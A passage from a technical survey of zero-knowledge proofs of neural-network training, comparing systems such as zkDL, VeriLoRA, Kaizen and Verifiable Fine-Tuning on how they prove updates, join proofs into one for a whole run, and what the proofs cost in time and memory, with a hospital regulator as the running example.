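Most of the online proof comes from the 256 batches, at about 765 kilobytes each, so ten passes over the data would produce a proof of around 2 gigabytes, which is manageable for logistic regression. Garg and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to handling deeper networks with piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU, but leave this to future work.

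### zkDL: all layers at once

Sun and colleagues prove the steps of a deep network with the equations in the table above. ReLU is not a polynomial, so it interrupts the GKR chain, and the company has to commit to the bits of the values before and after every ReLU. Sun and colleagues use these commitments to let the regulator check each layer independently. The regulator can check the third layer without first getting a claim from the fourth, and it can check step 500 alongside step 1.

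They call the resulting design FAC4DNN, a flat arithmetic circuit for deep neural networks. It stacks matrix products of the same size into one larger table with extra index bits. For two products, the regulator picks a random $w$ and checks

$$(1-w)\,\tilde C_1(x,y) + w\,\tilde C_2(x,y) = \sum_k \Big((1-w)\,\tilde A_1(x,k)\,\tilde B_1(k,y) + w\,\tilde A_2(x,k)\,\tilde B_2(k,y)\Big)$$

A thousand products need only ten extra rounds, and a graphics processor can work on all of them in parallel.

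The full protocol also stops the prover from choosing the sign bit of an input that is exactly zero, which the simplified ReLU equations of the previous section allowed. It writes each input in two's complement, the usual binary format for signed integers. With $Q$ bits, a top bit (the sign bit) of 1 contributes $-2^{Q-1}$, and the other bits can add at most $2^{Q-1}-1$, so any number with a top bit of 1 is negative, and zero has only one representation.

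The test network had eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and more than 10 million weights, and learned to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 64. The proving time per update depends heavily on how many updates the company proves together:

| How the company groups the proof | Proving, per update | Checking, per update |
|---|---|---|
| One layer after another | 49 seconds | 46 seconds |
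| All layers of one update | 6.2 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| 4 updates together | 1.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| 16 updates together | 0.84 seconds | 0.84 seconds |
| 1,024 updates together | 0.86 seconds | 0.19 seconds |

The figure of less than a second per update is thus an average over at least 16 updates. Proving a single update on its own takes a company about six seconds. For small groups of updates, the regulator takes as long to check the proof as the company takes to produce it, because much of the checking has to happen in sequence and gains little from a graphics processor.

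For a fully connected network with ReLU activations and squared error, the proof shows that the committed gradients follow from the committed batch and weights, and that the new weights follow from the old ones. The conditions that Sun and colleagues call necessary and sufficient take the batch as given and include no check that it came from the agreed records in the agreed order. The hospital's regulator would have to add one, for instance with the Merkle tree described earlier.

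Sun and colleagues also give too little detail about the weight update, saying only that it depends on the chosen optimizer. The security theorem assumes that ReLU is the only operation that goes beyond addition and multiplication. But in fixed-point arithmetic, multiplying the gradient by the learning rate requires rescaling, which requires range proofs. For plain gradient descent, the missing part is one rescaling per weight, which their bit technique could handle with some extra work.

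### Fine-tuning on top of frozen weights

Large language models have a thousand times as many weights as the zkDL network, and after a normal training step all of them are different. Fine-tuning does not have to change them all. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the trainer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + UV$$

If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096 and the inner dimension of $UV$ is 8, $W$ has 16.8 million entries, while $U$ and $V$ together have 65,536. If $G$ is the gradient for $W'$, the gradient for $U$ is $GV^{\top}$ and the gradient for $V$ is $U^{\top}G$.

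In *VeriLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues prove this kind of fine-tuning for models with up to 13 billion weights. They first released the system in 2025 as zkLoRA and presented it under the new name at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Each layer's attention mechanism combines information from different words, and they train adapters for only one of its matrices, the *value projection*. The proof uses sumcheck for the matrix products and lookups for the activation function and softmax. To keep the softmax tables small, the prover splits each exponent into five digits, looks up the exponential of each and multiplies the results.

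They measured single training steps on one text, using one graphics processor. These are the figures for the fastest and the slowest of six models:

| Model | Proving | Checking | Committing | Size of commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion weights | 122 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 156 seconds | 136 MB |
| OPT, 13 billion weights | 249 seconds | 3.7 seconds | 554 seconds | 233 MB |

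The frozen base model helps mainly in the last two columns. A company that changed all 13 billion weights would have to commit to them again after every step, which would take more than nine minutes each time. With frozen weights, it commits to them once, and later steps need new commitments only for the small matrices and the intermediate values. If the base model is public, the regulator can also confirm that the company started from the right weights. Freezing saves much less on the rest of the proof, because the text still has to pass through every layer and the gradient has to pass back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters in the early ones. The weight update takes less than 0.2 seconds to prove.

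In Liao and colleagues' measurements, an ordinary fine-tuning step on the 3-billion-weight model takes 0.89 seconds. Proving takes about 137 times as long, or 312 times with the commitments. Both figures are lower than the slowdown of about three orders of magnitude that they describe.

The description of the protocol has several problems, though, and a regulator should resolve them before relying on such a proof. First, in the matrix check, Liao and colleagues sum the difference between $C$ and $AB$ over all rows and columns and prove that the total is zero. This is weaker than the check at a random point, because errors can cancel. In the example modulo 97, the company could replace the top row of $C$, 19 and 22, with 20 and 21. The total would stay the same and the proof would pass, whereas at the point (3, 5) the change shifts $\tilde C$ by 18. The standard remedy, which adds little computation,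 is for the verifier to fix a random row and column point first. The published code may already do this.

A second problem is that the paper's gradient formula omits a term. Each layer of these models adds its result to its own input, so part of the gradient should flow back unchanged. In the single-number case, the output $o + h(o)$ has derivative $1 + h'(o)$, but the formula includes only the second term. If $h'(o)$ is 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 instead of 1.1. The formula also treats normalization as multiplication by a fixed number. Even a valid proof of this formula would therefore certify a different training procedure from ordinary LoRA.

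None of the five sub-protocols covers the inverse square root in normalization. Adding it would probably have little effect on the total time, since normalization took about 3 of the 41 to 59 seconds in the forward passes that Liang and colleagues measured. Other parts could need less computation, because Liao and colleagues use lookups for transposes and entrywise products, which sumcheck can handle without tables.

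Like zkDL, VeriLoRA takes the batch as given. Akgül and colleagues propose a proof for LoRA that must also show that every batch was drawn according to a public rule. The proof's three public inputs are a hash of the starting model, a commitment to the data set, and a description of the training program that includes this rule.

### Security against quantum computers

zkDL and VeriLoRA both build their commitments on elliptic curves. In the simplest form, which Sun and colleagues describe, a commitment to the numbers $s_1, \dots, s_d$ with a random $r$ is

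$$c = h^{r}\, g_1^{s_1}\, g_2^{s_2} \cdots g_d^{s_d}$$

where $h$ and the $g_i$ are public elements of a group. Suppose somebody found the number $a$ for which $g_1 = h^a$. They could then raise $s_1$ by 1 and lower $r$ by $a$, and $c$ would stay the same. The commitment would no longer bind them to anything. Finding $a$ is the discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible for ordinary computers but not for a large quantum computer.

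Ray and El Jazmi (2025), in *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation*, present a proof of the backward pass that they describe as secure against quantum computers. It is a STARK, a type of proof that relies on hash functions instead of elliptic curves. Known quantum algorithms could break elliptic-curve cryptography, but no comparable attack on hash functions is known. They wrote the training program in Rust with fixed-point numbers and ran it in a virtual machine that produces the proof. They report that the prover's time grows in proportion to the size of the computation, and the verifier's in proportion to the logarithm of that size. Garg and colleagues also use hash functions instead of elliptic curves, but chose them for speed.

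The commitment above would hide the hospital's patient records even from a quantum computer built twenty years from now, because for any other set of numbers there is some $r$ that gives the same $c$. A regulator can also rely on a proof checked today, since nobody can yet forge one. A proof first checked after such machines exist is riskier, because a company could have forged and backdated it. The regulator should therefore keep a dated copy of the original.

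## Joining the updates into a proof of the whole run

Valid proofs of individual gradient updates don't establish that the updates belong to the same run. If a company gave the regulator 10,000 separate proofs, one per update, all of them could be valid even if the company had swapped in a rival's network between two updates.

To rule this out, each proof has to include the commitments to its starting and final weights, and the regulator has to check that each final commitment matches the next proof's starting commitment. A hiding commitment contains fresh randomness, so two commitments made separately to the same weights look different. The company therefore has to start each proof from the previous proof's final commitment instead of making a new one.

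The regulator's work still grows with the length of the run. In the fine-tuning system of Akgül and colleagues, the proof of one update is 220 kilobytes and takes 7.6 milliseconds to check, so 10,000 of them would total 2.2 gigabytes and take 76 seconds to check. One regulator could manage that, but it would be a burden for every hospital that wants to check the network for itself. Joining the proofs is meant to produce a single short proof that takes no longer to check after a million updates than after ten. It does not save the company any work, because proving the whole training process takes work in proportion to the number of iterations, as Tan and colleagues point out.

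### A proof that covers the previous proof

Cryptographers call this goal *incrementally verifiable computation*. The computation applies the same function $F$ over and over:

$$z_t = F(z_{t-1}, \omega_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the state after step $t$ and $\omega_t$ is the private input for that step. After each step the prover produces a proof $\pi_t$ that $t$ applications of $F$ lead from $z_0$ to $z_t$. The time to extend the proof by one step, the size of the proof and the time to check it must not grow with $t$.

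The classic way to achieve this is a *recursive proof*. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the company can write the verifier as a circuit and prove that it accepts. At step $t$ the company proves that it knows $z_{t-1}$, $\omega_t$ and $\pi_{t-1}$ with

$$z_t = F(z_{t-1}, \omega_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Verify}(t-1, z_0, z_{t-1}, \pi_{t-1}) = \text{accept}$$

The first step has no earlier proof, so the circuit instead checks that the state is $z_0$. In training, the weights are secret, and the state contains a commitment to them.

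The earlier example with two patients shows what the company passes on at each stage. Both patients are in every batch, $D$ is the hospital group's commitment to their records, and $C_0$ is the commitment to the starting weights (0.1, 0).

1. The first update gives the weights (0, 0.08). The company commits to them as $C_1$ and makes a proof $\pi_1$ that the records in $D$ turn the weights in $C_0$ into those in $C_1$. It passes on the counter 1, $C_1$ and $\pi_1$, and privately keeps the weights and the randomness that open $C_1$.
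2. The new predictions are 0.66 and 0.5, the gradient is (0.66, −0.68) and the weights become (−0.066, 0.148), with commitment $C_2$. The proof $\pi_2$ covers this arithmetic, starting from the weights in $C_1$, and also the fact that the verifier accepts $\pi_1$ for the counter 1 and $C_1$. The company passes on the counter 2, $C_2$ and $\pi_2$, and can delete $\pi_1$.
3. The predictions are now 0.73 and 0.368, the gradient is (0.466, −0.54) and the weights become (−0.1126, 0.202), with commitment $C_3$. The proof $\pi_3$ covers this arithmetic and the check of $\pi_2$.

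The regulator receives $D$, $C_0$, $C_3$, the number 3 and $\pi_3$, and checks only $\pi_3$. To substitute other weights before the third update, the company would need a valid proof that two correct updates had produced them.

The formal security argument works backwards. A hypothetical program extracts $\pi_2$ from any company able to produce $\pi_3$, then extracts $\pi_1$. Its running time can multiply at each stage, so the standard argument strictly covers only short chains. No known attack exploits this gap, but designers can narrow it by joining the proofs in pairs, then joining the results in pairs, until one proof remains. For 10,000 updates, this makes the chain only 14 levels deep.

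### Folding two computations into one

A recursive circuit has to contain the whole verifier, which can take a lot of computation to prove. *Folding* postpones the checking instead. The prover merges the old computation with the new one and carries the merged version forward.

Suppose the circuit is a single multiplication, $ab = c$, with arithmetic modulo 97. Update 1 gives 3 × 4 = 12 and update 2 gives 5 × 6 = 30. Adding a multiple of one equation's numbers to the other's does not give a correct multiplication, because the product has cross terms. Folding therefore uses a looser equation with two extra numbers:

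$$ab = uc + e$$

An ordinary multiplication has $u = 1$ and $e = 0$. The company works out the mismatch, 3 × 6 + 5 × 4 − 12 − 30 = −4, and commits to it. Then it gets a random $r$ and forms

$$a = 3+5r, \quad b = 4+6r, \quad c = 12+30r, \quad u = 1+r, \quad e = -4r$$

For $r = 2$ the folded equation is 13 × 16 = 3 × 72 − 8, which is correct and now stands for both multiplications. If the company had claimed that 5 × 6 = 31, the folded equation would hold only if the mismatch were $-5-r$, so the company would have had to predict $r$ before committing.

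A real circuit has millions of multiplications, and the company folds all of them with the same $r$. With elliptic-curve commitments, anyone can combine the commitments to the old numbers into a commitment to the folded ones. The circuit for the next update only has to do this small combination. After the last update, the company proves the one remaining folded computation in zero knowledge.

*Aggregation* is a looser term for merging several proofs, or several claims within them, into one. zkDL, for example, proves up to 1,024 updates together, but the company has to finish all of them before proving starts. *Stackproofs* (Eagen, Gabizon and colleagues, 2024) contrasts incrementally verifiable computation with a setting in which the computation ends before the proving starts. Waiting until the end makes it possible to add consistency checks on the whole computation.

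A secret shuffle would need such a check. Suppose the company must use each of four records once per pass without revealing the order. For a random $\beta$, it can multiply $\beta + i$ for every record number $i$ that it used, and compare the result with the product for all four records. If $\beta = 10$, the correct product, 11 × 12 × 13 × 14, is 65 modulo 97. Using record 2 twice and leaving out record 3 gives 60. As with any challenge, the company has to fix the order before it learns $\beta$, so in a proof that grows with the run it would have to commit to the order of each pass before the pass begins. An agreed seed avoids this difficulty because the circuit for each update can compute its own batch from the seed and the counter.

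### Kaizen

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that applies recursion to deep networks trained by mini-batch gradient descent. After each iteration, the company has a commitment to the current weights and a short proof that covers every iteration so far. According to the 2023 survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, each round of training previously needed its own proof, so the total proof size grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

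For each iteration, Kaizen first proves the update with a GKR-style proof optimized for gradient descent. As in the previous section, a series of sumchecks reduces the claims about the new weights to claims about committed tables. Kaizen then recursively composes this proof with the proof from the iteration before.

Most of a GKR verifier's work is easy to put in a circuit, because it consists of adding a few numbers and evaluating short polynomials. Checking the polynomial commitments is harder, since the verifier must confirm that large committed tables have the claimed values at the random points. Abbaszadeh and colleagues therefore use *aggregatable* polynomial commitments. These extend the random merging of claims from the previous section to claims about different tables, so the recursive circuit has far fewer openings to check.

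The test network was a version of VGG-11, an image classifier, with 10 million weights and batches of 16 images. In the first preprint, from February 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues report these figures:

| Measure | Kaizen, February 2024 preprint |
|---|---|
| Proving time per iteration | 22 minutes |
| Proving speed compared with generic recursive proofs | 43 times as fast |
| Prover's memory overhead compared with generic recursive proofs | At least 224 times lower |
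| Size of the proof for the whole run | 1.36 MB |
| Checking time for the whole run | 103 milliseconds |

They presented the work at the security conference CCS later that year. Liang and colleagues cite a proving time of about 15 minutes per iteration. Even at that rate, proving one pass over 50,000 images would take more than a month.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* points out that the results are for one batch step on a simplified VGG-11, smaller than the original. The timings are therefore a poor guide to larger networks. The constant proof size is more dependable because it follows from the construction, in which the proof has the same form for every iteration.

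The 2025 attacks on the Fiat-Shamir step of some GKR-based systems mean that designers have to re-check recursive constructions, because a circuit that checks a non-interactive proof must compute the hash function that generates the proof's challenges. Designers can have an independent party choose the circuit, or they can use a hash function too complex for the circuit to compute. In a recursive system, the second option means using different hash functions at neighbouring levels.

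### Networks that read sequences

The hospital's network might also have to read a sequence, such as a patient's blood pressure every hour. A recurrent neural network keeps a list of numbers, $h_j$, as its memory, and updates it with the same weights at every reading $x_j$:

$$h_j = \tanh(Ux_j + Wh_{j-1})$$

The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Because an early reading can affect a much later prediction, the trainer has to send the error back through all the hours, a method called backpropagation through time. If $e_j$ is the gradient that reaches $h_j$ directly from the prediction at hour $j$, then

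$$\delta_j = (1-h_j^2)\odot(e_j + W^{\top}\delta_{j+1}), \qquad \text{gradient for } W = \sum_j \delta_j h_{j-1}^{\top}$$

A proof of one update now also has to link the hourly steps within that update. It has to show that the company used the same $W$ at every hour, that the backward pass used the same memories as the forward pass, and that the sum includes every hour. Without the last check, the company could leave out the hours in which a patient's condition suddenly worsened, and the network would learn less from them.

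Li and Fan (2025), in *SUMMER*, describe their system as the first to prove the whole training process for recurrent neural networks. It uses sumchecks to prove the arithmetic of backpropagation through time and lookups to prove tanh and softmax. To join the updates, the system folds the commitments and proofs with Merkle trees. A Merkle tree commits to the proofs but doesn't verify them, so the system also composes the sumcheck and lookup proofs recursively.

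Li and Fan's test network processes text one character at a time and has 12 million weights. Proving each iteration takes 70.1 seconds, while the standard recursive approach they used as a baseline takes about ten minutes and needs more than ten times as much memory. The final proof is 165 kilobytes, about an eighth of the size of Kaizen's, and takes 20 milliseconds to check, however many iterations it covers. Proving times are harder to compare with Kaizen's because an iteration on a short text and one on 16 images involve different amounts of computation. Li and Fan revised the paper in July 2026 for a European security conference.

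### The optimizer's memory

In plain gradient descent, the weights and the position in the batch order are all that the next update needs. Developers of language models usually prefer AdamW, an optimizer that also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

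$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\left(\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\epsilon} + \lambda w_{t-1}\right)$$

The state that passes from one update to the next therefore contains three numbers per trainable weight, and the proof has to commit to all of them. If it covered only the weights, the company could make up new averages before each update and use them to steer the network.

Akgül and colleagues include both averages in Verifiable Fine-Tuning (VFT), their system for fine-tuning language models with LoRA. VFT commits to the averages at each step, and the step's circuit checks the AdamW formulas. When the researchers deliberately changed the learning rate or $\beta_2$ during a run, the proofs failed immediately.

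However, their formal statement fixes only the starting weights and does not require the averages to start at zero. Suppose some weight has a gradient of 0.01 in the first update. With their settings of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the fraction in the formula is almost exactly 1 if both averages start at zero. If $m_0$ is 1 instead, the fraction is about 901. By choosing a different $m_0$ for each weight, the company could move the weights to almost any values and still satisfy every equation. An easy fix is for the circuit to also check at the first step that both averages start at zero. The software may already do this.

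Akgül and colleagues also report a precision that is too low for the optimizer's formula. Their default setting keeps 14 binary digits after the point, so the smallest positive number is about 0.00006. Each update adds only a twentieth of the new gradient's square to $v$, so if $v$ starts at zero, any gradient smaller than about 0.025 leaves it there. Their $\epsilon$ of 0.00000001 also rounds to zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Gradients are normally this small, because they limit the length of the whole gradient to 1. With a million trainable weights, a typical entry is then at most 0.001. The optimizer must use a finer scale than they report, or some rule that they do not describe.

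### From single steps to certificates

VFT joins its proofs in a tree. A join takes two neighbouring proofs and checks that the first ends at the hash with which the second begins. It does this first within each epoch, or pass through the data, and then across epochs. Each step also extends a running hash of the model's history:

$$h_{t+1} = H(h_t \,\|\, H(\Delta_t) \,\|\, \eta_t \,\|\, \text{meta}_t)$$

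Here $\Delta_t$ is the change to the weights, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, and the last item includes the batch and the step number. Leaving out or reordering a step changes every later hash. Elsewhere, Akgül and colleagues define $h_t$ differently, as a hash of the current weights. Someone who receives the finished model can recompute a hash of its weights but not a hash of its history, so the final proof has to connect the two.

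The epoch certificates can also enforce rules about totals, which can't be checked from a single update. In their experiments, Akgül and colleagues limited an epoch to 600 medical examples and set other quotas. The prover adds up the examples of each type and proves that the totals stay within the limits, without revealing which examples it used.

For texts of 2,048 tokens, proving one step takes 16.8 seconds when the inner dimension of the LoRA matrices is 8, and 31.2 seconds when it is 16. The joined proofs are much smaller than the collection they replace:

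| Proof | Size | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 220 KB | 7.6 milliseconds |
| One epoch of 10,000 updates | 2.6 MB | 132 milliseconds |
| The whole run | 4.1 MB | 181 milliseconds |

Joining the 10,000 proofs takes 8.7 minutes on four graphics processors, or about 0.05 seconds per join, which is remarkably quick given that each join must prove two other proofs valid. The epoch of 10,000 updates also does not fit the described experiment, since one pass over 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes only 3,125 updates.

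The times per step are also hard to judge. Xia and colleagues list the size of the base model as not reported, and Akgül and colleagues describe their software only as "a modern SNARK/STARK stack with native recursion". Liao and colleagues needed at least 122 seconds to prove one LoRA step. However, their smallest model in that comparison had 3 billion weights, and VFT's may be much smaller. VFT is a useful design for joining fine-tuning steps, but its figures need an independent test before a regulator relies on them.

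### Stopping, resuming and going back

Trainers often do not know in advance how long a run will be, since they may train until the loss on unseen data stops improving. Kaizen allows this because it produces a complete proof after every iteration. The public statement has to include the number of updates so that the regulator can compare it with the declared number.

If the declared procedure contains a stopping rule instead, the circuit has to apply it. For a rule such as "stop after three passes without improvement", the state would also include the lowest loss so far and the number of passes since then. The company would have to commit to the unseen data before training and prove the loss on that data after each pass, which adds a forward pass for every test record each time.

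Trainers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, in case a machine fails. To resume a proven run after a crash, the company needs a checkpoint that includes the weights, the optimizer's averages, the counter, the randomness that opens the commitments, and the latest proof. With only the weights, it can continue training but not the proof. Akgül and colleagues suggest publishing the epoch certificates during the run so that an auditor can follow its progress.

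The company can also train an approved network further when next year's patient records arrive. It starts a new proof from the old final commitment, $C_3$ in the three-update example, and makes a new commitment to the enlarged set of records. The regulator keeps the old proof and checks the new one.

Removing a patient's record takes more computation, because every update after the record's first use depends on it. Akgül and colleagues propose rerunning the affected steps without the record and issuing a new proof. In a run with several passes over the data, every record is first used in the first pass, so the company would have to repeat nearly the whole run and prove it again.

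## What the proofs cost and where the cost arises

The main burden on a company that proves its training is *proving time*, the time its machines take to produce the proof. The *prover overhead* is the proving time divided by the time the same training takes without a proof. The company also needs enough memory to hold all the values the prover works on at once. The regulator cares more about the size of the proof and the *verification time*, the time needed to check the proof.

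The table lists published figures for systems from the earlier sections. The Kaizen figures are those that Liang and colleagues quote in their comparison.

| System | What the figures cover | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' system | Logistic regression on 262,144 records | 518 s, plus 3,690 s for data checks | 27 s |
| Confidential-DPproof | A whole run of logistic regression with noise | 100 hours | 100 hours, because the auditor takes part throughout |
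| zkDL | One update of 10 million weights on 64 images | 0.84 s (average over 16 updates) | 0.84 s |
| Kaizen | One update of 10 million weights on 16 images | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | 0.13 s for the whole run |
| SUMMER | One update of 12 million weights on text | 70 s | 0.02 s for the whole run |
| VeriDP | One image, 11.2 million weights | At least 8.3 s | 0.005 s for the whole run |
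| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step on one text, 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 s, plus 156 to 554 s for commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One LoRA step, model size not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 s | 0.008 s |
| zkLLMPoT | One test of a finished model, 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 s, plus commitments | Under 0.5 s |

These figures are not enough to rank the systems. zkDL appears to be about 4,000 times as fast as Kaizen per image, but it ran on a graphics processor and proved the training of a fully connected network. Kaizen's network is convolutional, so it applies each weight at many positions in an image and does more arithmetic per weight. Kaizen also joins each proof to the previous ones, which zkDL does not do. Other systems differ in field size, rounding, text length and security level (the amount of computation a forger would need).

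Even the figures for a single system vary. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), the later version of Kaizen takes 15 minutes per update and is 24 times as fast and 27 times as memory-efficient as generic recursive proofs. The first preprint reported a longer time but larger speed and memory advantages, presumably because its baseline was weaker. Liang and colleagues also found that their prover ran up to 70 times slower when other people were using the same graphics processor.

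### Where six provers spend their time

In November 2026, Xia and colleagues published measurements of six provers and divided each one's running time into the same categories. VeriLoRA and VeriDP prove training, while zkLLM and DeepProve prove the answers of language models. The researchers ran the other two, Expander and ZKTorch, on single building blocks of a network. Taotao Wang, one of the study's three authors, also co-wrote VeriLoRA, so the study is not an independent test of that system.

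The operation that takes the most time varies between systems. Sumcheck takes 80% to 85% of Expander's time, while commitments take 56% of ZKTorch's. In zkLLM, opening commitments takes the most time for a text of 1,024 tokens, at 36%, and generating the witness takes the most for 2,048 tokens, at 44%.

The VeriLoRA measurements are the most useful ones for training. They cover one fine-tuning step on one text, using a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory:

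| Weights | Tokens in the text | Proving | Checking | Peak memory on the graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 | 38 s | 12 s | 13.6 GB |
| 7 billion | 512 | 76 s | 18 s | 18.5 GB |
| 7 billion | 2,048 | 253 s | 40 s | 39.9 GB |
| 13 billion | 64 | 45 s | 13 s | 20.6 GB |
| 13 billion | 512 | 95 s | 20 s | 27.2 GB |
| 13 billion | 2,048 | 327 s | 47 s | 56.2 GB |

Training on a text 32 times as long takes only about seven times as long to prove, partly because the prover opens the commitments to the frozen weights once per step, whatever the length of the text. Those openings take about 11.5 seconds for the smaller model and 12.4 for the larger one, and vary by less than 1%. The time to open the commitments to the intermediate values rises from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds for the smaller model. Opening the commitments to the frozen weights therefore accounts for 30% of that model's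 proving time at 64 tokens but less than 5% at 2,048. Lookups take between 27% and 39% of VeriLoRA's time, and at 2,048 tokens they take longer than all the openings together.

For a model with 7 billion weights, Xia and colleagues measured a checking time of nearly 12 seconds even for the shortest text, whereas Liao and colleagues report 2.2 seconds in the VeriLoRA paper.

They also put the prover overhead for this model at 5,000 to 11,100 times, which seems too high. At 2,048 tokens, it would mean the step takes 0.023 seconds without a proof. The forward pass alone needs about 14 trillion multiplications and additions, and their graphics processor can do at most about 156 trillion a second, so the pass takes at least 0.09 seconds. The backward pass takes at least as long. The baseline probably covers only part of the model, such as a single layer. If the 253 seconds of proving cover every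 layer, the overhead is less than 1,400 times. Using the 1.12 seconds that Liao and colleagues measured for an ordinary step, it would be about 230 times, although their text may have had a different length.

Xia and colleagues also individually timed seven *kernels*, the basic operations from which provers are built. The kernels are sumcheck, lookups, hashing, field multiplication, encoding data with an error-correcting code, a version of the Fourier transform for finite fields, and multi-scalar multiplication, which computes elliptic-curve commitments by combining many curve points.

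In these tests, the simplest kind of sumcheck was limited by how many integer instructions the processor can start per second, whereas earlier work treated sumcheck as mostly waiting for data from memory. Lookups lost time because parallel threads had to wait for one another. Faster memory would therefore speed up encoding, which does wait for data, but would do little for sumcheck or lookups.

### Why the witness is so large

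Memory can determine whether the company can produce a proof at all. For the model with 13 billion weights and a text of 2,048 tokens, VeriLoRA reports using 45 gigabytes, while an outside measurement found 56. Both figures are too large for a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, but the step runs on an 80-gigabyte one. Akgül and colleagues report that Verifiable Fine-Tuning needs 24 to 38 gigabytes per step. Moving data between devices took at most 8% of the proving time wherever Xia and colleagues measured it, so memory limits which proofs can run more than it slows them down.

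A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format. For one fine-tuning step on such a model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total, roughly 200 times as much. One reason is that its field elements are about 256 bits wide, 16 times the usual width, so the weights alone would fill 224 gigabytes.

The witness also contains every intermediate value. In each of its 32 layers, this model has 32 attention units, and each unit computes a score for every pair of tokens, which determines how strongly one token affects the other. A text of 2,048 tokens therefore produces

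$$32 \times 32 \times 2048^2 \approx 4.3 \text{ billion}$$

scores, or 137 gigabytes at 32 bytes each. VeriLoRA splits each score into five digits for the lookups, and the digits take up another 690 gigabytes. Every digit then needs at least one further value for the lookup argument. The gradients add more again, whereas a proof of a model's answer does not need them.

The prover works through the layers in turn and reuses memory, so its peak memory use stays below 80 gigabytes rather than reaching the full 2.9 terabytes.

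### How long a whole run would take

Kaizen's test network would need 3,125 updates for one pass over 50,000 images in batches of 16. Proving each update takes 15 minutes, so proving the whole pass would take about 33 days. If the 218 seconds per update for commitments are additional, as the comparison by Liang and colleagues suggests, the pass would take about 40 days. A run of 100 passes would take at least nine years.

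For comparison, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that training a similar network and having an auditor repeat the work takes six seconds per update, or about five hours for the whole pass. But the auditor has to see the training data, which the law forbids in the hospital example.

Proving a thousand fine-tuning steps would take about 69 hours at VeriLoRA's slowest published time of 249 seconds per step, or 91 hours at the 327 seconds that Xia and colleagues measured for a long text. Each of these steps uses only one text. With 16 texts per step, the 69 hours would become 46 days if the time grew in proportion, though sharing the openings of the frozen weights would save a little.

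VeriLoRA produces a separate proof for each step, so the time the regulator spends checking proofs also grows with the number of steps. Checking a thousand proofs takes about an hour at 3.7 seconds each and 13 hours at 47 seconds each.

The company can shorten the wait by proving different updates on different machines in parallel. It can do this once training has finished, because it then has all the intermediate values or can recompute them from saved copies. A hundred graphics processors could prove the thousand fine-tuning steps in about 42 minutes. The total machine time would still be 69 hours, so the company's bill for hardware and electricity would stay about the same.

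In a chain of recursive proofs such as Kaizen's, part of each proof has to wait for the one before it. Joining the proofs in pairs, as the previous section describes, avoids most of this waiting. Extra machines also do not help with a single step too large for any one of them, unless the company splits the prover across machines and moves large tables between them.

### Making proofs cheaper

Using a smaller field saves time. A processor that works with 32-bit numbers has to split a 256-bit number into eight pieces, so multiplying two of them takes up to 64 small multiplications, plus more work to reduce the result modulo the prime. Multiplying two 31-bit numbers takes only one. When Xia and colleagues switched from elliptic-curve commitments over a 254-bit field to hash-based ones over a 31-bit field for a single layer of a language model, proving time fell from about 14 seconds to 9 and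 checking time from 6 seconds to 2.4, but the proof became seven times as large. Because the commitment scheme changed at the same time, it is unclear how much of this came from the smaller field. A small field also makes a challenge easier to guess, so designers combine several small elements into each challenge, which reduces the time saved.

Provers could also use the same low-precision arithmetic as the models. In a blog post cited by Xia and colleagues, the company Attestable reports using 8-bit integer multiplication to prove the answers of a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens per second on one graphics processor. This is about 20 times zkLLM's published rate on a model less than half the size. Training is harder because such coarse rounding would erase small weight updates.

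LoRA already lets the company reuse the commitments to the frozen weights. Based on tests by Liang and colleagues, this saves 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights at every step. Provers could also merge many openings of the same weights into a few larger ones. This could cut VeriLoRA's proving time by at most 30% on very short texts and by less than 5% on long ones.

Apparent software improvements do not always reduce proving time either. Xia and colleagues made four to zkLLM, and together they cut the proving time only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Keeping the program running between stages saved 2.3 seconds, and no longer writing intermediate values to disk saved 1.3. But a supposedly faster method for multi-scalar multiplication added 1.3 seconds, and a new way of generating the witness added 2.2. During these tests they also found that the version they used would accept altered weights,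 because it does not link the weight values to the claim it proves. Speed measurements of research code may therefore leave out work that a secure system would have to do.

#### Faster hardware

*ZKProphet* (2025), a study of provers on graphics processors, notes that multi-scalar multiplication has traditionally taken about 70% of the running time and has been the main target for acceleration. If a chip made this operation ten times as fast and nothing else changed, the prover would run only about 2.7 times as fast.

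Measurements of two designs also show that speeding up one part of a proof speeds up the whole much less. Farheen and Tsoutsos (2026) point out in *Chimera* that each round of sumcheck depends on challenges from earlier rounds, so faster arithmetic alone is not enough. Their system made sumcheck about eight times as fast, but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Another design, covered in the review by Xia and colleagues, makes commitments up to 264 times as fast, but a complete proof only 3.9 times as fast.

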